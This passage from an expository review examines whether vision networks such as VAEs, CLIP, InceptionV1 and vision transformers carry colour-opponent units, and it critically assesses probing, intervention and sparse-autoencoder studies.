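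Other researchers have fed VAEs pictures of a single flat colour. *The Latent Color Subspace* (2026) reports that, for 400 such pictures, three principal components accounted for all the variance in FLUX's averaged codes. One ran from light to dark, and the other two formed a hue circle. Three numbers fully describe a flat picture, so its code could vary in at most three independent ways. The encoder could still have bent that three-dimensional set through many more dimensions, but it did not.

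Arias, Solà and colleagues (2025), in *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models*, did the same with 300 colours and a VAE with four units in its code:

| Component | Share of variance | What it carries | Units that contribute most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6% | Intensity | First and second |
| 2 | 31.7% | Green against magenta | Third, then fourth |
| 3 | 13.5% | Blue against orange | Fourth, then third |
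| 4 | 0.2% | Almost nothing | First and second |

The green–magenta component has a larger share of the variance than the blue–orange one, although blue–orange differences are larger in photographs. The 300 test colours covered the hue circle evenly and were symmetric in red, green and blue, so their variance was equal in every direction of the colour plane. If the encoder is roughly linear, the unequal shares come from the encoder, which amplifies green–magenta by about √(31.7/13.5) ≈ 1.5 times as much as blue–orange. Whitening would also amplify the smaller colour difference more, by a factor of about three in the earlier worked example. The encoder seems to whiten only partially, as the redundancy account would predict for a code that has to tolerate some noise.

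Only the third of the four units comes close to being a pure colour unit. When Arias and colleagues decoded grey shapes from it alone, they recovered about 4% of the structure that the full code preserved. They recovered 56% from the fourth unit, which also carries colour, not far below the 72% from the first.

### Colour-selective units in CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match 400 million internet pictures with their captions. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) measured individual units in a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder. They calculated each unit's response index from the 100 ImageNet patches that excited it most. The share of colour-selective units was slightly smaller than in networks trained to recognise objects.

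They also found a correlation of 0.965 between the preferred hues of CLIP's colour-selective units and the hues of ImageNet photographs. They interpret this as a trace of ImageNet training, because they assume that CLIP's image encoder was trained on ImageNet before it was trained on captions. If that were true, this CLIP would not count as a network trained without class labels.

The correlation is inconclusive because the method takes each unit's preferred hue from ImageNet patches. Even if each unit's coloured patches were chosen at random, the average hues would still tend to follow ImageNet's distribution, with many orange units and few purple ones, whatever the network had learned from. Repeating the measurement with the hues of all the photographs rotated would distinguish the units' own preferences from those produced by the photographs, because only the latter would rotate too.

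Units in networks trained on captions can respond to a colour's name, a complication that classifiers mostly lack. Arias and colleagues tested CLIP on 495,000 pictures of colour words printed in other colours, such as the word "green" in red letters on a blue background. When the task was to identify the colour of the letters, CLIP's output was correct for only 2.35% of the pictures. It matched the written word for 59.53% and the background colour for 38.03%.

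Some units responded to one colour whether it appeared in the letters, in the background or as a written word. These units were in fairly shallow layers, whereas earlier studies had found units that combine words and images only in deep layers. Deeper layers had more units that responded to particular colour words. None of these measurements included a baseline or a test for inhibition, so they show that the units are selective for colour but not whether they are colour-opponent.

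### How similar two colours look to a network

Most recent studies of large encoders do not examine units at all. They compare the output vectors, or embeddings, that an encoder gives for different colours, and ask whether colours that people find similar also have similar embeddings. A high score is compatible with having no opponent units. Here are two ways of coding red and yellow:

| Code | Red | Yellow | Cosine similarity |
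|---|---|---|---|
| Three units that copy red, green and blue | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 0.71 |
| One brightness unit and two opponent units | (0.58, 0.71, 0.41) | (1.15, 0, 0.82) | 0.71 |

The second code is a rotation of the first, with units proportional to R + G + B, R − G and R + G − 2B. Rotation does not change any cosine similarity, so any measure computed from them gives both codes the same score.

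Within that limit, the studies are useful for comparing training objectives. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, tested eleven vision transformers, a newer type of network that splits a picture into patches and lets information pass between all of them. They showed each one 330 Munsell colours, both as flat swatches and as shaded spheres, and calculated the distance between the embeddings of every pair. They then correlated these 54,285 distances with those in a model of human colour naming. The model, based on a survey of 2,496 people, gives each colour a degree of membership in 86 overlapping categories.

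Colours with similar names also tend to be close in standard colour spaces. Igali and Shamoi therefore calculated a second correlation that takes out ordinary perceptual distance. For the shaded spheres, the results were:

| Training | Number of encoders | Correlation with human naming | After removing perceptual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked reconstruction | 2 | 0.67 | 0.46 to 0.47 |
| Self-distillation | 2 | 0.55 to 0.58 | 0.23 to 0.25 |
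| Class labels | 2 | 0.46 to 0.56 | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| Captions | 5 | 0.44 to 0.56 | −0.03 to 0.28 |

The scores for masked reconstruction are separate from those of the other three groups, which overlap. The two encoders trained on class labels differed by 0.10 even though they used the same photographs, so size and other details of training also matter. Igali and Shamoi therefore claim that the scores are associated with the type of training, not that the objective causes the differences. The encoders hardly differed on a cruder measure of how well their embeddings fell into the human colour categories.

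In a layer-by-layer comparison where embeddings were averaged over patches in every encoder, the masked encoders agreed best with human colour naming at nearly every depth. This addresses a possible bias in the main comparison, which averaged over patches only for the masked encoders and used a single summary vector for the others. Averaging should preserve a picture's overall colour, so it could have favoured the masked encoders. They were also the only encoders whose agreement did not fall towards the output, while encoders trained on captions began high and declined steadily. Hence an encoder can represent much the same colour structure as other encoders in its early layers and lose it in later ones, where its training objective depends less on colour.

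Igali and Shamoi trained linear probes to predict the colour of either the main object in a photograph or the background. With caption-trained encoders, accuracy was 12 to 14 percentage points higher for the object than for the background. With masked encoders, the gap was at most 2 points. This fits the idea that captions are mostly about objects, but the averaging may also explain part of the difference, because an average over all patches gives the background more weight than a summary vector would.

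In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) looked at much finer differences. They used 18 reference colours, each surrounded by an ellipse of colours that people cannot tell from the reference. For each reference, they sampled 250 colours inside the ellipse and 250 just outside it, then selected the 250 whose embeddings were closest to the reference's. The score is the number of colours in both the selection and the ellipse, divided by the number in at least one of them.

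The best of the 50 encoders scored about 0.22, which Ehab and colleagues interpret as weak agreement with human vision. But by their description of the calculation, choosing colours at random should score about 0.33, because a random selection would include about 125 of the 250 colours inside the ellipse (125/375 ≈ 0.33). A score of 0.22 corresponds to only about 90. To score that low, an encoder would have to place colours outside the ellipse systematically closer to the reference than colours inside it, which is unlikely for all 50 encoders. The calculation probably differed from the description, and the absolute scores mean little until that difference is clear.

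The ranking may be more robust, although a faulty calculation would affect it too. Self-supervised encoders, which learn from pictures alone, generally did best. Caption-trained encoders were at both the top and the bottom, and VGG-16 did about as well as much larger modern networks. The VAE from Stable Diffusion did poorly, even though VAEs of this family have some of the clearest opponent axes. Opponent coding and humanlike sensitivity to small colour differences are evidently separate properties.

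Which training objective best matches people also depends on the human data used. Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, cited by Ehab and colleagues, compared 16 networks with people's similarity judgements for 93 colours and found that only CLIP models matched the fine structure of the judgements. In Igali and Shamoi's comparison with colour naming, however, CLIP did much worse than masked reconstruction.

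### Typical colours in grey pictures

A probe that reads "yellow" from an encoder may not be detecting a response to yellow light. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, collected pictures of 708 kinds of object that each have one typical colour, such as bananas. They converted the pictures to greyscale and evened out the brightness values, then trained probes to pick each object's typical colour from ten choices.

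On the grey pictures, the probes were right for 40% to 44% of the objects with each of the five encoders, which included CLIP, a self-distilled encoder and a masked one. Always answering "white", the most common colour, would be right for 14%. With the original colour pictures, accuracy was 33 to 40 percentage points higher. Larger encoders gave better results on the grey pictures. Within the self-distilled DINOv2 family, accuracy rose from 41.8% with the smallest version to 48.0% with the largest.

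A control with recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, confirmed that no visible colour had leaked through. After conversion to greyscale, the probes could not recover the blue but could recover the strawberry's usual red about as well as from ordinary pictures. For most of the encoders, one probe's predicted colour matched the typical colour of the object predicted by a second probe in roughly 55% to 65% of cases, even when the second probe predicted the wrong object.

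It is less clear whether the knowledge of colour is in the encoder or the probe. Chen and colleagues tested each probe on kinds of object that were absent from its training, so it could not have memorised that bananas are yellow. However, it could have learned the colour from lemons and daffodils if the encoder gives bananas a similar embedding. The colour would then come from the probe, and an encoder trained only on greyscale photographs might do nearly as well. Training one would be a good way to find out how much the encoder itself has learned about colour.

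Chen and colleagues observed something similar in three complete systems that answer questions about pictures. They showed the systems the grey pictures and asked for the colour of each object. The systems gave the correct answer, grey, for only 15% to 23% of the objects. The objects' typical colours probably caused at least some of the errors, though the systems may also avoid the answer "gray".

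Deep units and directions in an embedding may respond to an object, such as a banana, rather than to its colour. First-layer filters don't have this problem because they cover too little of a picture to recognise an object. Separating the two kinds of response requires images of the same object in several colours and in grey. The recoloured patches that Flachot and Gegenfurtner used for classifiers are therefore suitable, but a collection of ordinary photographs is not.

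### When colour features appear during training

The learning model discussed earlier predicts that networks learn brightness before colour, which could be tested by tracking a network's features throughout training. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) tracked the features of a small vision transformer over 300 passes through ImageNet. They used sparse autoencoders to extract candidate features from every layer and traced where each feature was easiest to detect. Features moved mostly towards earlier layers, and most of this movement happened early in training.

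The study does not show when colour features appear, however. Järve and colleagues sorted features only by whether they belonged to one class, to a group of related classes or to neither. Of the features they traced from the first pass, 755 of 825 belonged to neither, compared with 903 of 1,406 from the last. Colour features could be in either of these sets. The network also learned from class labels, and the features came from its summary vector rather than from individual patches, where simple local colours would be easier to find.

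Järve and colleagues suggest using linear probes to trace known attributes through training. This would work for colour if the probes were trained on flat patches or recoloured objects. With ordinary photographs, a probe could become more accurate at predicting yellow only because the network had started to recognise bananas.

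## What a colour-opponent pattern allows an interpreter to say

When a researcher calls a unit a "blue–yellow detector", the name can stand for four different claims, and evidence for one of them is seldom enough for the others:

| Claim about | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The unit subtracts red and green from blue | The signs and sizes of its weights at each position |
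| Responses | Blue raises its output and yellow lowers it | Responses to both colours, measured against a stated baseline |
| Use | Later layers treat blue and yellow differently because of this unit | Its outgoing weights, and what happens when someone changes its output |
| Origin | Training produced it because of the colour statistics, or because the colours predict the labels | Retraining with other pictures or labels |

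*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven arguments for calling certain InceptionV1 units curve detectors, and offers them as a toolkit for other features. Four are evidence about how the units respond. Images optimised to excite the units contain curves, and so do the photographs that excite them most. The units respond as expected to artificial curves, and as a curve rotates, one unit stops responding as the next one starts. Olah and colleagues also read a curve-detecting procedure from the weights and imitated it with weights set by hand. The later units that take input from the curve detectors, such as circle detectors, detect features that involve curves, which is evidence about how the network uses the curve detectors.

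None of the seven arguments addresses why a unit formed. A unit could pass every test, and an interpreter still might not know whether it formed because of the statistics of photographs or because of the labels.

### Testing a unit that looks blue and yellow

Take a made-up first-layer unit whose picture shows a blue patch beside a dull yellow one. Its filter covers two positions:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
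|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.7 | −0.6 | 1.3 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.4 | 1.0 |

The filter has a bias of 0.3. Its weights on the left side oppose blue to red and green, and those on the right side do the reverse more weakly. This confirms the impression given by the picture, which alone could have been misleading because rescaling can make a filter that ignores blue look blue and yellow.

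For the responses, one shows the unit flat colours and greys, then patterns that suit its two sides:

| Image | Before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Black (baseline) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Mid-grey | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| White | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Blue | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Yellow | −0.6 | 0 |
| Red | −0.2 | 0 |
| Green | −0.1 | 0 |
| White beside black | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Blue beside yellow | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The unit is colour-opponent because blue raises its output above the baseline and yellow lowers it, while brightness hardly matters. It responds most strongly to blue on the left and yellow on the right. But "blue–yellow" is too narrow a name for its output. Yellow inhibits the unit most before the ReLU, but yellow, red and green all give zero output after it, so a later layer that receives input only from this unit can't distinguish the three colours.

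The outgoing weights show what later layers could do with the signal. Here are three possible units in the next layer, each reading only this one:

| | Yellow | Black | Mid-grey | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the first-layer unit | 0 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Reader with weight 1, bias −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Reader with weight −1, bias 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
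| Reader with weight 1, bias 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

The reader with a bias of −0.4 uses the unit as a plain blue detector. Its output is the same for yellow as for grey, so the unit's inhibition has no effect on it. The reader with a negative weight responds equally to yellow, red and green. Only the reader with a bias of zero preserves the whole range from yellow through grey to blue. One opponent unit can thus serve as a blue detector in one circuit and an absence-of-blue detector in another. Readers in trained networks combine many inputs, which makes their biases harder to interpret, so outgoing weights suggest a use but don't prove it.

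Intervening on the unit gives better evidence. Setting its output to zero can mislead, because this unit outputs zero for yellow. Later layers would receive the signal for a yellow patch at every position, and any damage might come from that false signal. Replacing the output with the unit's response to grey, 0.35, or with its median output over many photographs avoids most of this problem.

An interpreter can then repeat the intervention on recoloured photographs. Suppose neutralising the unit lowers accuracy on pictures of blue objects by ten percentage points. If the drop almost disappears when those objects are made grey at the same brightness, the unit was contributing information about their colour. If the drop is still ten points, the network was using the unit for something else, perhaps a faint edge. Grey objects are unfamiliar to the network and will lower its accuracy whether or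 not the unit is neutralised. Recolouring the objects yellow would show whether later layers use the inhibition. If they use the unit only as a blue detector, they should receive the same signal from it for yellow as for grey.

So far the tests have used a finished network. Origin requires new ones, and no particular unit survives retraining, so the researcher has to compare populations: train several networks under each condition and measure how much of the first layer's colour weight lies along the blue–yellow direction. Three changes are informative:

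| Change to the training | Result that supports a statistical reading | Result that supports a semantic reading |
|---|---|---|
| Same photographs, with labels that blue and yellow do not predict | As many blue–yellow units | Far fewer |
| Same photographs, with labels that depend on blue and yellow | As many | More |
| Original labels, with blue and yellow exchanged at random each time a picture appears | As many | Far fewer |

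The exchange randomly reverses the sign of the blue–yellow component, as in the section on training experiments, but leaves the other components unchanged. If the units disappeared, another run with random labels and unaltered colours would test whether memorising pictures is enough to produce them. The row with colour-dependent labels offers the weakest evidence of the three, because extra units would show only that labels can have this effect, not that ordinary object labels do.

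A fourth experiment, doubling the size of the blue–yellow component to see whether its weights shrink, would not distinguish between the two readings. The weights should shrink under both, because a unit needs only half the weight to give the same response to a signal twice as large, whatever made the signal worth learning.

### When a single unit deserves a name

All these tests start from a single unit, but a layer can carry the same colour information in a rotated set of filters. Suppose one filter computes b, the strength of blue against yellow, and another computes r, the strength of red against green. Two other filters could instead compute (b + r)/√2 and (b − r)/√2, which respond most strongly to violet and cyan respectively. If nothing clips the outputs, the next layer can recover b and r exactly from either pair. The network would then work just as well with the rotated pair, in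 which neither filter fits the blue–yellow label, even though that label correctly describes a filter in the original pair.

The ReLU can change this. For a pure red patch, b is 0 and r is 1, so with no bias the original pair outputs 0 and 1. The rotated pair computes 0.71 and −0.71, and the ReLU turns the negative value into 0. Undoing the rotation then gives 0.5 and 0.5, as if the patch were half blue. If every unit had a bias of 2, no value would fall below zero and the rotation would be harmless.

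This suggests a test for trained networks. An interpreter can rotate the weights of two colour filters, leave their biases unchanged, and adjust the next layer so that it would undo the rotation exactly if the ReLU clipped nothing. If the network's accuracy drops, the original axes matter because of the ReLU, and naming the two units separately is justified. If accuracy barely changes, the two units carry colour jointly, and naming them separately adds no information.

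Later layers can also single out a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the units in a layer, that no unit computes alone. If many later units combine their inputs to respond to b and ignore r, then b is a meaningful quantity in the network even when it is spread over ten units. Olah and colleagues therefore define a feature as a direction. They did so partly because some units are polysemantic, which means they respond to unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

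### Sparse autoencoders

Olah and colleagues suspect that polysemantic units arise from superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has units. If so, an interpreter has to start by finding the directions that represent features, rather than looking at units one by one.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to do this. It is a small separate network that re-describes a layer's activity using many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the standard form. If x is the list of a layer's outputs at one position in the picture, then

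z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z contains the strengths of the features, and each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_i

which is the same trade-off between error and sparsity as in sparse coding. For a layer with 768 outputs, Stevens and colleagues used 24,576 features. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and simply keeps the k largest strengths at each position.

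Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have found colour features in several networks. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on InceptionV1's first five layers. Researchers who sorted the network's units by hand had been unable to categorise one unit in the second layer. The SAE split it into features for brightness gradients at various orientations, features for colour contrast, and complex Gabor filters. An interpreter who looked only at the unit could have missed its role in detecting colour contrast.

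However, the features an SAE finds depend partly on its settings. Gorton found a feature that responded to curves in two very different orientations, and suspected it was an SAE error. With a higher sparsity penalty, this feature became weaker, while the features for each single orientation became stronger. Gorton describes the work as a very early report and gives examples instead of counts, so the work doesn't show how common colour-contrast features are.

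Deeper in the same network, each layer consists of parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, found that colour features in the layer mixed4d drew largely on the branch with 1 by 1 filters, which read a single position, while features for animal parts drew more on the branch with 5 by 5 filters. This resembles the division between AlexNet's two processors, although Bozoukov's finding is based on a selection of features. Bozoukov also trained the SAEs on only the ten most active positions in each picture. This excluded most of the background, so the SAEs may have missed features for plain coloured areas such as sky.

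The widest survey, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), describes SAEs for the layers of three transformers: one trained on class labels, CLIP, and the self-distilled DINOv2. People annotated about 6,600 features, 200 per layer. In all three networks, colour features were concentrated in the early layers and object features in the later ones. Many early features are active in only one or two patches of a picture, so the annotators could learn little from whole pictures and had to look at the patches themselves.

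The colour category in that survey includes features for one consistent colour and features for abrupt changes of colour, and the annotators judged both kinds by what excites the features. The survey therefore shows that transformers have colour features, but not that any of these features are colour-opponent.

In the network trained on labels, colour-contrast features in the first layer feed a line detector in the next, and line detectors feed curve detectors. For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the important features in the early layers are mostly green ones, followed by detectors for round shapes and then, at layer 9, a feature for Granny Smiths. This is some evidence that the same network uses colour both to find outlines and to identify objects.

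To test such circuits, the researchers kept only the chosen features and set the rest to their median values. Averaged over different circuit sizes, circuits built from features preserved 94% of the class score in the label-trained network, compared with 61% for circuits built from units. These results support the circuits as a whole but don't confirm the label a person gave each colour feature.

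### Separate features for opposite colours

An SAE might find one feature for red and another for green even from a single opponent unit, so finding two features doesn't establish that the network represents the colours separately. This point about SAEs is an inference rather than an experimental finding.

The strength of an SAE feature cannot normally be negative. To describe a red–green axis with one feature, the SAE has to start at one end, with a strength of 0 for green, 1 for grey and 2 for red. With two features it can start at grey instead and use a strength of 1 for either colour. The sparsity penalty charges for the total strength. In a made-up set of positions, the average charge would be:

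| Positions | One feature for the axis | Separate red and green features |
|---|---|---|
| 90% grey, 5% red, 5% green | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 50% red, 50% green | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Splitting the axis reduces the penalty tenfold when most positions are grey, but does not reduce it when none are. The split therefore depends on both the data and the penalty. Training a TopK SAE similarly favours splitting, because a single feature would take up one of the k places at every grey position.

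Photographs are much closer to the mostly grey case, and Belsten and colleagues' sparse coding model learned separate red and green vectors from photograph pixels alone. An SAE applied to a layer that preserves these statistics could find the same division for the same reason.

The main argument that SAE features reflect something in the network comes from experiments that change them. Stevens and colleagues used a picture of a blue jay in which an SAE trained on CLIP's activity had found a feature for blue feathers. They encoded the activity, lowered that one feature, decoded the result and added back what the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that nothing else changed. The prediction shifted to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. A feature that existed only in the SAE's description should not have such a specific effect on the network.

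In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) suppressed SAE features for blond hair, which is correlated with gender in CelebA and misleads a gender classifier. This raised accuracy in the worst-classified group from 77.78% to 81.11%, while suppressing units selected in the same way raised it to 78.89% at most. The gain is small, probably about six more pictures classified correctly out of 180, since all the reported percentages for this group are multiples of 1/180. The paper also reports the best SAE for each layer, which favours the method somewhat.

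They also tried strengthening features in CLIP. Of 12,000 features in a late layer, 1,322 had a strong and fairly specific effect on the output. A similar share of ordinary units had such an effect, but there are far more features than units. Steering a quarter of the features could bring up about 550 of the 5,000 words in a test vocabulary, while steering a quarter of the units could bring up about 50.

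These experiments show that the directions affect the network's behaviour, but not whether opposite colours have separate features. Lowering "blue" would move the activity from blue towards grey whether blue and yellow had separate features or were the two ends of one axis. Subtracting more of the blue direction than the picture contained could distinguish these cases, because the network should begin to respond as it does to yellow only if the colours share an axis. It would also help to compare the directions of the two features, which should be nearly opposite if they share an axis. "Blue feathers" also combines a colour with a part of a bird, so recoloured pictures would be needed to show how much of the effect is due to blue.

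### How well people can read the features

Much of this work relies on someone looking at a few pictures and naming what they have in common. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people do this for six vision transformers. They trained an SAE on the last layer of each network and showed participants nine photographs that strongly excited a feature, heatmaps of where it responded, and an artificial image optimised to excite it. Participants then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph or described the feature in a sentence. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

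In the table, a location score of 50 means people clicked where the feature's response was average. Plausibility measures how well the descriptions matched the photographs that excited the feature, and agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions were. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Network | Training | Location | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
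| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The features of the four networks trained without class labels were harder to interpret than those of ViT-B, which is about the same size. Part of the difference may come from how Colin and colleagues chose the features. They trained the SAEs on ImageNet and selected the features that mattered most for ImageNet classification, which may suit networks trained on class labels.

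People were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though they located these worst and agreed on them least. This overconfidence is easy with colour, because anyone can see that nine patches are blue.

Locality, or how concentrated a feature's response is in a small part of the picture, best predicted interpretability. Its rank correlations with the three interpretability measures were between 0.82 and 0.99. Features were also easier to interpret in networks that represented broad similarities between things in line with human judgements, with correlations of about 0.85 on one dataset and 0.6 to 0.7 on another. Sensitivity to fine visual similarities did not predict interpretability.

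The six networks that Colin and colleagues tested are too few to support their conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to how well a network performs. The correlation between plausibility and segmentation accuracy was −0.77, which narrowly missed statistical significance, while a correlation of 0.85 counted as significant. The data are compatible with either a fairly strong trade-off between interpretability and performance or no trade-off at all.

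The features also depend somewhat on the SAE's random start. When the team trained a second SAE on each network from a different start, between 50% and 84% of the original features had a counterpart, meaning a feature whose direction was within 60 degrees of the original. Claims about a colour feature are therefore safer if it reappears in several SAEs.

If locality makes features readable, early colour features should be among the easiest to read, since many respond to only a patch or two. But the study covered only last layers, and its tasks would also be a weak test of opponency. A participant who has seen nine blue patches can click on the blue part of a new photograph without knowing whether yellow suppresses the feature or leaves it inactive.
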